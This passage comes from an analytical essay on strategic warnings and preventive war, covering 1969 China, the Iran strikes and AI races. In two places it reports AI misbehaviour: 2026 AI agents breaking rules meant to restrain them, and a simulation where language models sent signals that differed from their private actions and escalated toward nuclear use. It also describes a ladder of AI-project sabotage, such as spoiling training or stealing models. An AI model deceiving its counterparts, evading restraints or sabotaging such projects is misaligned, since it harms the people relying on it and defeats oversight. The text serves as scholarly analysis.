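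Declassified papers in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) show that American officials disagreed about what Davydov wanted. William Rogers, the secretary of state, told President Nixon that the question was probably a curiosity and that the chance of a Soviet strike was below fifty-fifty. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wrote that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly." He feared that Moscow was trying to make Washington look like an accomplice, and asked Nixon to have American diplomats deplore the reports of a planned strike. Nixon initialled the request, but it is unclear whether the instruction went out.

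By then the story was public. On 27 August Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters that Moscow had been sounding out Communist governments in Eastern Europe about a strike, but he did not mention Moscow's approach to the United States. China set up a group to plan evacuations and air-raid shelters, and ordered its border provinces to mobilise.

Gerson thinks that Helms's disclosure persuaded Beijing, because Chinese leaders would have reasoned that Washington publicised the soundings only because it took them seriously. The timing makes this less certain. The evacuation group dates from 27 August, the same day as the disclosure, and a morning briefing in Washington would have been evening in Beijing, so China had probably begun to act before the news arrived. Soviet troops had also killed 38 Chinese soldiers in an ambush on 13 August, which surprised Mao.

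In early September the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, went to Hanoi for Ho Chi Minh's funeral and asked the Vietnamese to pass on a proposal to meet China's leaders. Mao accepted, and on 11 September Kosygin met Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, at Beijing airport. Zhou told him that China's nuclear force was small and its leaders were busy at home, but that if the Soviet Union destroyed Chinese nuclear bases, China would fight "to the bitter end." Formal border talks opened on 20 October, after China dropped its demand that Moscow first admit that the old border treaties were unequal. CIA analysts concluded that Beijing had "flinched".

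Fear of a Soviet attack led China to negotiate, but it also nearly caused a disaster. Chinese leaders noticed that Kosygin had never ruled out a nuclear strike. They expected one on 1 October, China's national day, and when nothing happened they decided that it would come with the Soviet negotiators' plane. Mao left Beijing, and on 18 October his deputy, Lin Biao, put China's nuclear forces on alert for the only time in their history. His order included a type of missile not yet in service.

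### Why no strike came

Gerson finds no evidence that Moscow ever seriously planned a nuclear strike, and thinks the soundings were a way to frighten China into negotiating. According to a Hoover Institution account, Moscow did seriously consider a strike, and Ho's death gave both sides a way out. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, recalled that the defence minister wanted to use nuclear weapons without restriction, while a senior officer, Nikolai Ogarkov, argued that this would mean world war.

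If Moscow was tempted to attack, it had good reasons to hold back. Soviet commanders could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, and they feared a long war against China's enormous army more than they feared its few missiles. American records show that US officials chose neutrality because open support for China would have wrecked relations with Moscow. The records do not support a Chinese magazine's 2010 claim that Kissinger had threatened nuclear retaliation against more than 130 Soviet cities and bases.

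The evidence supports Gerson's view that the soundings were mainly meant to put pressure on China, though only Soviet records could show whether some leaders intended to attack. If he is right, Helms helped Moscow by making its threat more believable. The restraint in 1969 also came largely from China, which agreed to talk, so the case gives only limited support to the idea that exposing a possible attack prevents it.

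### Iran before the attacks of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Before the attacks, officials' estimates of how close Iran was to a bomb ranged from days to years, partly because the officials were measuring different things.

Iran had about 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, most of the way to the 90% usually used in weapons. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran could probably produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in less than a week. It would then have to build a working device and fit it to a missile. People familiar with American assessments told CNN in June that Iran was up to three years from being able to make a weapon and deliver it to a target.

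The main disagreement was over whether Iran had decided to build a bomb at all.

- US intelligence: on 25 March Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites: on 12 June its board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said after the first attacks that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make a weapon.
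- Israel: on 13 June Netanyahu said that Iran had recently taken unprecedented steps to turn its uranium into weapons, and could have one within a few months or a year.

President Trump sided with Israel. On 17 June, when a reporter reminded him of Gabbard's testimony, he replied, "I don't care what she said." Three days later, Gabbard said that Iran could assemble a weapon within weeks or months if it decided to. This was compatible with her testimony in March, but she had shifted the emphasis from what Iran had decided to what it could do, much as estimates of the missile gap had focused on what Soviet factories could do.

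In the terms used here, Israel's attack was preventive, because even Netanyahu did not claim that Iran was about to use a bomb. Israel called it pre-emptive. Israel both issued the warning and carried out the attack, so its allies had to judge a claim about Iran from a government that wanted their support for a war.

### Iran before the war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, partly, Trump said, because he was concerned that Iran was rebuilding a weapons programme. Anews' *IAEA chief sees no evidence of 'structured' Iran nuclear weapons plan* (2026) reports Grossi's statement on 2 March that the agency saw no structured programme to make nuclear weapons. Republika's *Меѓународната агенција за атомска енергија* adds that he had seen no significant activity suggesting that Iran was rebuilding its large nuclear sites after the June 2025 attacks.

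Once the war had begun, Trump went further and said that without the attacks there would have been a nuclear war, according to Deccan Chronicle's *No Evidence of Iran Building Nuclear Bomb, Says IAEA*. Grossi replied that there were many reasons for concern, but that there "wasn't to be a bomb tomorrow or the day after tomorrow." He called the timelines "perhaps a bit subjective" and said that his agency did not judge intentions. According to Avaz's *Čelnik svjetske nuklearne agencije*, he also told NBC News that Iran in theory had enough uranium for more than ten warheads but had none.

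Grossi's statements in 2026 were weaker evidence than his similar statements in 2025. Until June 2025 his inspectors regularly visited the enrichment plants, so if they found nothing there, that was meaningful evidence. By March 2026 they had been shut out of the main sites for more than eight months. Satellites could still show whether Iran was rebuilding a large plant, but not whether it had moved uranium to a small workshop. Grossi acknowledged that governments might have intelligence they had not shared with him.

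The attacks made the next warning harder to check. In June 2026 the IAEA said in a confidential report that it had no information about Iran's stock of enriched uranium, according to Ynetnews' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal to end the war that month. Grossi said Iran's promise not to build a bomb would require "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts* reports that Western officials now see a greater risk of a secret Iranian bomb than before the first attacks. If they are right, the attacks destroyed buildings and machines but gave Iran more reason to hide what was left.

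Nobody can now show whether Iran would have built a bomb if Israel and the United States had waited, so Netanyahu and his critics can continue to disagree about whether the attacks prevented one.

### Attacking a programme that may not exist

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) uses a model of preventive war to show that a government can rationally attack a rival that has built nothing. The paper argues that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state can choose not to make, such as a bomb programme. Many other theories of preventive war assume that power shifts because one economy outgrows another. In the model, there is peace if the government can see its rival's investment perfectly, because a rival that began to build would face attack before it finished. War becomes possible when the programme might stay hidden.

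A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a strong state would lose 100 if a weaker rival got the bomb and 40 if it attacked the rival, and an attack would always prevent the bomb. The weaker state would gain 10 from the bomb, but the programme would cost it 8. War would hurt the weaker state equally with or without a programme, and the strong state cannot tell whether it has one.

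1. If the strong state never attacked, the weaker state would always build.
2. If the weaker state always built, the strong state would always attack, and building would be a waste.
3. If the weaker state therefore never built, the strong state would stop attacking, and building would pay again.

Neither side can follow a predictable policy. In the stable outcome, the weaker state builds 40% of the time, so the strong state loses an average of 40 by waiting, the same as it loses by attacking. The strong state attacks 20% of the time, so the weaker state has an 80% chance of keeping its gain of 10, and its average gain just covers the cost of the programme.

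Now suppose that better aircraft cut the strong state's loss from attacking to 20. The table shows what would happen in 100 such disputes.

| | Attack costs 40 | Attack costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker states that build | 40 | 20 |
| Attacks on a real programme | 8 | 4 |
| Attacks on a state with no programme | 12 | 16 |

Making an attack easier deters half of the programmes, but the strong state now acts on a 20% suspicion instead of a 40% one, and mistaken attacks rise from 12 to 16. Debs and Monteiro also conclude, from a fuller model, that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming. They apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended his nuclear programme in 1991.

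Even a modest chance of detection changes the result. Suppose the weaker state would lose ten times as much from an attack as it would gain from a weapon, and the strong state has a better than one in ten chance of finding a programme in time. The weaker state then expects to lose by building, even if the strong state attacks only when it has proof, so there are no programmes and no attacks. By this reasoning, the loss of inspections in Iran after June 2025 was dangerous for both sides, because Iran had a better chance of hiding a programme and its enemies had more reason to attack without proof of one.

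Iran only partly fits the model, because its enrichment was known and the dispute was over how it intended to use the uranium. *Hedging for Better Bets* argues that uncertainty leads to war less easily than this model implies, because a declining state can contain a rising one with limited measures short of war. A hostile rising state then gains less by pretending to cooperate, so cooperation by a rising state is better evidence that it is friendly. In the paper's own model, preventive war is rational only when the declining state already knows that the two states' goals are incompatible.

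States have to estimate future power from past and present capabilities, and *Peaceful Uncertainty* finds that models which ignore this predict too many wars. The paper deals with uncertainty about how far power will shift, while Debs and Monteiro deal with uncertainty about whether a rival is hiding a weapon. A leader who is unsure how much a rival's growth will matter can wait and see, but one who fears a hidden bomb may not learn whether it exists until it is too late to act.

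### When the warning gives no date

A state warned that a rival is "close" still does not know how long it can wait for better evidence. Suppose the strong state in the example thinks there is an even chance that its rival has a programme, and would again lose 40 by attacking. Its spies expect to know for certain in six months. If it waits and they find no programme, it loses nothing. If they find an unfinished programme, it can still attack and lose 40. If the rival finishes the bomb first, the strong state loses 100.

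If a real programme has only a 10% chance of finishing within the six months, the expected loss from waiting is 23, and the strong state should wait. If the chance is 80%, the expected loss is 44, and it should attack at once. The two choices are equally good when the chance is two in three. A warning that the rival needs at least a year would make waiting the better choice. If the warning gives no date, each adviser has to estimate the chance, and those who already want to attack will give a high estimate.

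The sender also risks less by leaving out the date, because no single day can then prove the warning wrong and a rival can remain close to a bomb for decades. Netanyahu said in 1992 that Iran would be able to make a bomb within three to five years. He can reply that sabotage, sanctions and diplomacy delayed Iran, which may be true, but a recipient needs to know what evidence would have proved him wrong.

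A recipient should therefore ask whether the rival is close to having the material, having a working weapon or being able to deliver it. Vagueness matters less when the first response is small. Einstein gave no date either, but Roosevelt's committee could have stopped its experiments at any time, whereas nobody can undo an air strike if inspectors later find nothing.

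## Warnings about a rival's AI programme

A government can receive two different warnings about a rival and artificial intelligence. One is that the rival is about to gain a decisive lead, much as Einstein and Szilárd feared Germany would build an atomic bomb. The other is that the rival is about to sabotage or bomb an AI project.

A warning that a rival is gaining a decisive lead in AI raises the question of whether to stop it first, as the nuclear warnings did. A warning that the rival plans sabotage is more like the warnings of attack that Israel received in 1973. The recipient can guard its project, move it or tell the rival that it knows of the plan, but it may also decide to sabotage the rival's project first.

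A warning that a rival is close to a breakthrough and a warning that a rival is planning sabotage can each lead to the other. Suppose Beijing hears that an American company is months from a breakthrough and prepares to sabotage its data centres. American intelligence notices and warns Washington, which moves the work somewhere more secret or hurries to finish it. Beijing will take either step as proof that the original warning was right.

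### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that fear of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which either superpower could answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

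A state that is close to building such a system endangers its rivals, because it could either lose control of the system, which may then threaten everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate them. The rivals therefore have reason to disable the project. AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, so a government that bids for dominance should expect to fail. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China are already in this position, and that it requires no treaty, only that both governments recognise it.

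The paper sets out an escalation ladder with five levels.

- Espionage: spies read developers' messages and break into their devices and offices.
- Covert sabotage: hackers or insiders steal a model, quietly spoil its training or make its chips fail more often.
- Overt sabotage: hackers delete code or openly attack data centres and the power plants that supply them.
- Physical attack: a state bombs a data centre or its power plant.
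- Wider hostilities: a state attacks many data centres at once or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Defending a project against all this would be difficult. No data centre above ground can currently withstand hypersonic missiles. By the paper's estimate, an underground one would take three to five times as long to build, and the whole project might cost several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and a rival could attack before the builders had finished.

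### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that states will have to work to maintain the standoff. They want rival governments to make the escalation ladder clear to each other, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want states to improve their cyber weapons, which would make missiles unnecessary, and to build large data centres far from cities. Inspections could distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services, and controls on chip smuggling could keep reckless regimes out of the competition. The rivals could also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

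Some of this advice is hard to combine. Training a large model often goes wrong by itself, so a saboteur can make an attack look like a bug. The paper counts this as an advantage because it limits the diplomatic damage. But a victim that blames a bug learns nothing about its rival's readiness to attack, and one that knows how easily sabotage can pass for a bug may instead blame its rival for an ordinary failure.

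Espionage causes a similar problem, because hackers can often use the same access to read a system or damage it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) mention Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that American agencies say has kept access to critical infrastructure in the United States. They suggest such access might already let China cut the power to important military data centres. An analyst who finds the hackers still does not know whether China plans to cut the power.

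MAIM, like the standoff between Schelling's gunfighters, is stable only if the victim can still hit back, here by sabotaging the attacker's project. If a state's best hackers were AI systems running in the data centre that its rival had just disabled, it might have no way to respond. Each side would then have a strong reason to attack first, so a warning of sabotage would be especially dangerous.

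### Whether anyone could see the lead coming

Mutual assured destruction threatens punishment for a nuclear attack, which a government could hardly overlook, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) threatens punishment for progress in AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may therefore disagree about how much the same project changes the balance of power.

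Timing makes this worse, because a saboteur has to wait until the evidence justifies an attack but strike before the rival has a system it can use. Hendrycks and colleagues most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Even a tenfold increase in speed would fit a decade of progress into a year. At that rate, if a warning came two months late, the rival would already have made progress that now takes 20 months.

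An intelligence recursion might also have no obvious start. Rendall and colleagues think an early stage is arguably visible already, because AI systems that write code now do a crucial part of AI engineering. If laboratories hand over the work gradually, a rival could single out any month as the dangerous one.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says that spying on AI companies is easy. At most of them, a spy would need only one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in the messaging program Slack. Spying would probably reveal what a company was trying to build, but not whether the next version would work.

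Two further objections concern the sabotage itself. Experts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop a determined rival, and Rendall and colleagues list several views, including one in a RAND commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. A company that keeps copies of its work might lose only a few months and then rebuild with better security. Bombing would do more damage, but the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". They cite *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

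RAND's researchers also doubt that AI will lead to preventive war. Patell and Guest place Burdette and his RAND colleagues among those who think it least likely, and Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who think it most likely. If RAND is right, war is less likely than MAIM's supporters think, but the threat of sabotage is also less likely to restrain anyone.

Cheap and deniable attacks are more plausible than bombing. But as in the earlier example of the hidden bomb programme, making attacks easier could make mistaken ones more common. Each mistake would do less harm than an air strike, as long as the victim did not retaliate with something worse.

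Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended MAIM in a 2025 reply, arguing that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". If so, even an imperfect threat may be a government's best protection. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja do not consider whether a leading state could earn trust by its behaviour.

### Whether a leading state can show restraint

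*Demonstrating Restraint* asks how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use an AI lead to threaten their survival. Its main model has three steps.

1. Chance decides whether the leading state is restrained or aggressive, and only the leading state knows which. It then chooses how strong a signal of restraint to send.
2. Its rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive conflict. If it does, the game ends.
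3. If there is no conflict, the leading state gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Suppose each side would lose 40 in a preventive conflict. If the leading state exploited its advantage, the rival would lose 100. An aggressive leader would gain 60 by doing so, and a restrained one would gain nothing. The rival would then expect to lose less by attacking if it thought the chance of exploitation was above 40%.

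Patell and Guest examine four kinds of signal. A signal distinguishes a restrained leader from an aggressive one if only the restrained leader would send it.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Does it separate the types? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost, such as money spent now | At once, whatever it does later | No |
| Instalment cost, such as a yearly payment | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Tying hands, such as a public promise | Only if it exploits its lead | Only with an added assumption |
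| Reducible cost, such as a deposit | At once, but it gets the money back if it holds back | Only with an added assumption |

Sunk costs fail as a signal of restraint because an aggressive leader has more to gain by avoiding a conflict. If the rival will attack unless it sees a signal, a restrained leader would give up as much as 40 to prevent the attack. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 100, because it would avoid the same loss of 40 and later gain 60. The aggressive leader will therefore match any sacrifice that the restrained leader is willing to make. Instalments fail for the same reason.

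If the penalty for breaking a public promise is 30, an aggressive leader will make the promise, break it and still come out 30 ahead. If the penalty is more than 60, even an aggressive leader will keep the promise. The rival is then safe, although it still does not know which type of leader it faces. A large enough deposit has the same effect.

A promise or a deposit can distinguish an aggressive leader from a restrained one only if the aggressive leader would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. Suppose it fears that its rival will catch up, and counts an unused advantage as a loss of 50. If the penalty for breaking the promise is 120, the aggressive leader loses 60 by promising and then exploiting its advantage, 50 by promising and holding back, and 40 by fighting at once. It therefore refuses to promise, while a restrained leader promises and loses nothing. But the refusal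 reveals that the leader is aggressive, and the rival responds by attacking.

The model assumes that leaders do not change. In an appendix, Patell and Guest let a restrained leader turn aggressive after sending its signal, perhaps because of an election or because power has changed its aims. With the numbers above, the rival will still attack if it puts the chance of such a change above 40%. They treat a leader who turns aggressive as certain to exploit its advantage, but a large enough penalty would restrain that leader too, unless it valued dominance more than the people who set the penalty had expected.

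The practical difficulty is making the penalty large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant United States would have less reason to care what other countries thought. One of the paper's more promising ideas is to keep a large number of AI chips in a country that Washington does not control. American companies could use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. But powerful AI might make the United States rich enough to afford the loss easily or strong enough to take the chips back by force.

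Assurances of restraint can more easily prevent an attack when the rival is unsure that it faces any danger. Suppose the rival would lose 1,000 instead of 100 if exploited, because its survival is at stake. It should then attack if the chance of exploitation is above 4%. Suppose it also thinks there is a 30% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States is on track to get one, and a 40% chance that the United States would exploit that advantage. Multiplying these gives a 6% chance of exploitation, so the rival attacks. If American assurances reduce the last figure from 40% to 25%, the chance of exploitation falls to just under 4%, and the rival waits.

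Suppose an ally now warns the rival that an American laboratory is close to success, and the rival raises the middle figure from 50% to 90%. The total rises to almost 7%, and the assurances are no longer enough. A warning of a decisive lead can therefore cause an attack without changing anyone's view of American intentions.

The leader may also be a company with few links to its government. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that played the board game Go better than any human. The analysts repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. A foreign government may react similarly to news about any American laboratory, so an assurance from the laboratory alone would probably not be enough.

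### Why waiting may not protect the follower

The side that is behind can also respond by racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026, first circulated in December 2025) examines a race in which two players may each deploy AGI before it is safe. The first to deploy takes nearly all the benefit if the system works as its makers intend, but both players suffer the same disaster if it does not.

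Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 6, and there is a 60% chance that the system is safe. Each player would lose 200 in a disaster. The player who deploys first expects to gain 60 from the prize but lose 80 from the risk of disaster and 6 on deployment, a net loss of 26. The follower gets no prize and still bears the risk, so it expects to lose 80. Each player would therefore rather deploy first, even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region".

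The disaster would harm both players equally, even if one waited, so the risk does not affect the choice between leading and following. With these numbers, deploying first is better whenever the prize is worth more than 10, however bad the disaster would be. But the first player would expect a gain only if the prize were worth more than about 143. If the disaster's damage were 400, this second threshold would rise to about 277 and the first would stay at 10, so a worse disaster widens the suicide region between them.

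This result assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, that both players face the same disaster, and that the chance of disaster does not depend on who deploys. The most important assumption is that if one player waits, the other will deploy. Tan defends this by saying that the race is already under way. He contrasts his paper with a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose whether to start racing, and both hold back if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first.

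The table shows how much depends on this assumption. It uses the same numbers, but each player may doubt that the other will deploy. If neither deploys, both get 0.

| Loss from a disaster | Result of deploying first | Result if the rival deploys | A player deploys if it thinks the chance of the rival deploying exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +34 | −20 | any chance at all, even zero |
| 200 | −26 | −80 | about 33% |
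| 400 | −106 | −160 | about 66% |

Tan notes that deploying first is always 54 better than following. But if the rival might also wait, the worse the potential disaster, the more willing a player is to hold back. The race then resembles Schelling's problem of the homeowner and the burglar. A warning that the rival is about to deploy can push a player past its threshold for deploying, and a believable report that the rival is waiting can keep it below that threshold.

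Tan reaches a similar conclusion about monitoring. The leading player can take its time over safety if inspectors show that the rival is years away, but the player that is behind may rush out an unsafe system if they show that its rival is nearly ready. Tan proposes reducing this danger by promising the loser a share of the prize. In the example where a disaster means a loss of 200, that share would have to be about 48% for the players to wait as long as their joint interest requires.

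A warning that the rival is careless may be even more dangerous. If a player thinks its own system is 60% likely to be safe and its rival's only 50%, deploying first also seems to reduce the risk of disaster. If a disaster means a loss of 200, this adds 20 to the advantage of going first. A worse disaster does affect the choice here, but by increasing the player's incentive to deploy first.

### Warnings that sound like science fiction

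These dangers depend on leaders taking the warning seriously, and Rendall and colleagues argue that they may not. Nobody has built a superintelligent system, so policymakers have no concrete evidence or experience of one and are likely to dismiss the idea as science fiction. A leader who does not believe that a rival can gain lasting dominance through AI has little reason to start a war to prevent it.

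The same disbelief could make other dangers worse. A leader who finds superintelligence absurd may also ignore the risk of losing control of it and see no need for safety rules or talks with a rival. Disbelief could also disappear suddenly. Rendall and colleagues think states would be much more likely to risk war if they could see that a rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. A government that had ignored earlier warnings would then have little time to consider any response except force.

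Events in 2026 have weakened part of this argument. Intrusions by AI agents that year, including one at the AI company Hugging Face, gave officials an example of systems breaking rules meant to restrain them. The incident channel that Washington announced in September, after President Trump met Xi Jinping, suggests that both governments now take some AI dangers seriously. But the intrusions do not show that a state is about to achieve lasting dominance, and there is still no public proof that one could.

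In September 2026 Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and dismissed calls to slow down. If he meant this literally, he believes the race could be decisive but does not think it needs much restraint. Leaders who doubt that the race could be decisive have less reason to start a preventive war. His belief would remove that protection, and safety would still be neglected.

His government's actions have been more mixed. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips, and has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that China was about to win a decisive race would hardly do this. The slogan commits the government to nothing, so the chip sales are probably better evidence of what it believes.

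Recipients should also ask who benefits from a warning that China is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find little sign of such a race in China's public behaviour. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would gain from lighter regulation, as the Air Force stood to gain from high estimates of Soviet missiles. China could still have a secret programme. But if China's leaders hear often enough that the United States is racing to beat them, they may start a race they had not planned.

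### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Governments have never faced a crisis over superintelligence, so some researchers use simulations. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

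On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The two did not have to match, so a model could promise restraint while preparing an attack. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told that this was an accident.

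Payne reports that threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. When both sides had high credibility, each had reason to take the other's signals seriously, and the conflict sped up instead of being deterred. No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. These findings fit the view that a warning can provoke an attack when it is believed.

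Deadlines also changed the results. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline but three-quarters of those with one. When it was about to lose a game with a deadline, it could become willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. A warning that names a date might put similar pressure on a human leader, but the simulation cannot show that it would.

GPT-5.2's overall record implies that it played only four games without a deadline against the other models, and an evenly matched player would lose four in a row about one time in 16. The 329 turns are not independent, because each depends on earlier turns in the same game. With so few games spread over seven scenarios, it is hard to tell whether credibility sped up the fighting or the most dangerous scenarios produced both.

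Even thousands of games would be weak evidence about governments, because a language model has no cities to lose, no cabinet to persuade and no generals who might refuse an order. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne's results are more useful to a government considering whether to ask such a model if it should believe a warning.

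## Whom to warn, and whether to do it in public

The sender of a warning has to decide who should hear it: its own allies, the expected target, a state with influence over the attacker, the attacker itself or the public. This is true whether the danger is an army on a border or a rival's AI laboratory.

### The expected target

The expected target usually has the most to gain from a warning. It can move its aircraft, call up reservists and protect its computer networks, and a private message lets it start without alarming its citizens. But large preparations are hard to hide. Once thousands of reservists leave their jobs, the sender should expect the attacker to soon guess that someone has warned the target.

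A warned target may also do something the sender does not want, such as striking first or asking for weapons the sender would rather keep. Silence is also risky, because a target that survives a surprise attack and learns that an ally saw it coming will find it hard to trust that ally again.

### Allies and intermediaries

A warned ally can prepare sanctions, send weapons or compare the warning with its own intelligence. In early 1917 Britain gave American diplomats a decoded telegram from the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, who had offered to support Mexico's claims to American territory if Mexico entered the war. President Wilson's government published the telegram, and the United States declared war on Germany about five weeks later, partly because of the telegram and partly because German submarines were attacking American shipping. Zimmermann helped the British by admitting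 that he had sent it, which few governments would do.

In 2003 the Bush administration used its intelligence about Iraq to lobby Canada and France, but Dylan and Maguire note that neither joined the invasion. Allies are less likely to accept a warning when they dislike the policy that comes with it. Briefing more governments also makes a leak more likely.

A state with influence over the attacker may be able to stop the attack. After the Soviet message about the Kalahari in 1977, the United States and other Western governments pressed South Africa, which promised not to carry out a nuclear test. The same approach failed with China before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. According to *The New York Times*, American officials spent about three months showing Chinese officials intelligence on the Russian build-up and asking them to intervene. The Chinese refused, and the Americans later learned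 that China had shared the information with Russia. The United States had its own reasons to oppose a South African bomb, whereas China saw little reason to obstruct Russia. A sender should show such an intermediary only what it is willing to let the attacker see.

### The attacker and the public

Sometimes the sender warns the attacker directly. Before Burns's trip to Moscow in 2021, the CIA had occasionally sent another senior official, John McLaughlin, to give Russian officials messages based on secret intelligence. Dylan and Maguire say the purpose was to let the Russians "know that you knew". If the message stays private, the attacker can give up its plan without admitting it had one. But it may instead look for the leak, change the date or attack sooner. The warning is also likely to sound like a threat, because the attacker will wonder what the sender means to do about the plan.

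A public warning reaches people diplomats cannot brief, including civilians who may want to leave and researchers who can check satellite pictures. But it risks raising a false alarm, and it can also do harm inside the sender's own government. Harrington (2022), in *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*, fears that agencies worried about disclosure might share less with the mid-level officials who do most of the work on policy. Agencies that expect politicians to publish their findings may also start looking for information that supports the government's policy.

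### Whether public words count for more

Fearon developed the best-known argument for making threats in public. A leader who publicly threatens war and then backs down may look weak or dishonest to voters, a penalty political scientists call an audience cost. A bluffing leader has more reason to fear this penalty, so a public threat should be more believable than a private one, which the leader can drop without voters noticing.

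Critics, including Jack Snyder, Erica Borghard and Marc Trachtenberg, doubt that audience costs matter much in real crises. Others, such as Shuhei Kurizaki, defend private diplomacy. Kurizaki argues that a public threat also puts the other side's reputation at stake, so a leader who would have given way in private may refuse in public. Private threats are risky too, because governments are slower to believe a state they have caught bluffing.

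Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, tested these ideas on the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, using more than 18,000 declassified documents. West Berlin was a Western-held enclave inside East Germany, and Khrushchev twice threatened to hand control of the routes into it to the East Germans. The figures here come from the April 2018 manuscript.

- Private messages: 3,977 State Department documents, mostly cables from American diplomats in Germany and Moscow.
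- Public statements: 10,715 Soviet broadcasts and press releases that a CIA service had translated.
- American reactions: 3,726 White House documents about Berlin.

To measure actions, Katagiri and Min searched *New York Times* coverage and found 91 hostile military events. In 81 of these, Soviet or East German forces stopped or detained military convoys and transports. The others included seven nuclear or missile tests and the building of the Berlin Wall.

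Katagiri and Min define resolve as willingness to use force over Berlin. They divided the documents into passages of about 300 words and classified roughly 1,900 by hand, marking whether each expressed Soviet resolve or, in the White House papers, American concern about it. They trained a statistical model on these passages to classify the other 35,000 or so by the words they contained. They could then test whether White House concern rose in weeks with more threats or hostile acts.

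The table shows how much one more signal raised the number of White House documents expressing concern, after allowing for American elections, other disputes with Moscow and the change of president in 1961.

| One more signal | Short-term increase | Long-term increase |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile military act | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Private threat from a senior official | 2.1% | 5.4% |
| Public threat from a senior official | 1.1% | 2.8% |

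Actions had the largest effect, though none of the effects was large, and the effect of public threats was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The White House produced about 2.5 such documents in an average week, and even in the long run it took seven or eight private threats from senior officials to add one more.

Katagiri and Min think public statements had less effect because they were noisier. Soviet leaders were addressing their own citizens and allies as well as Washington, and their public statements varied more in hostility than their private ones. This was still true at the height of the crisis in 1961, although that period was too short to test what influenced the White House.

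The paper also describes a misunderstanding during the Middle East war of October 1973, when the United States put its forces on high alert to show Moscow that it was serious. The alert puzzled Soviet leaders, many of whom concluded that President Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

The evidence that actions matter more than words is stronger than the evidence that private words matter more than public ones. For senior officials, the estimated effect of public threats is so imprecise that the true effect could be as large as that of private threats. The study also counts expressions of concern, which may show what officials were paying attention to rather than what they believed. The Soviet Union is also a poor test of audience costs, because Khrushchev had no voters to punish him for backing down.

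### From threats to warnings about someone else

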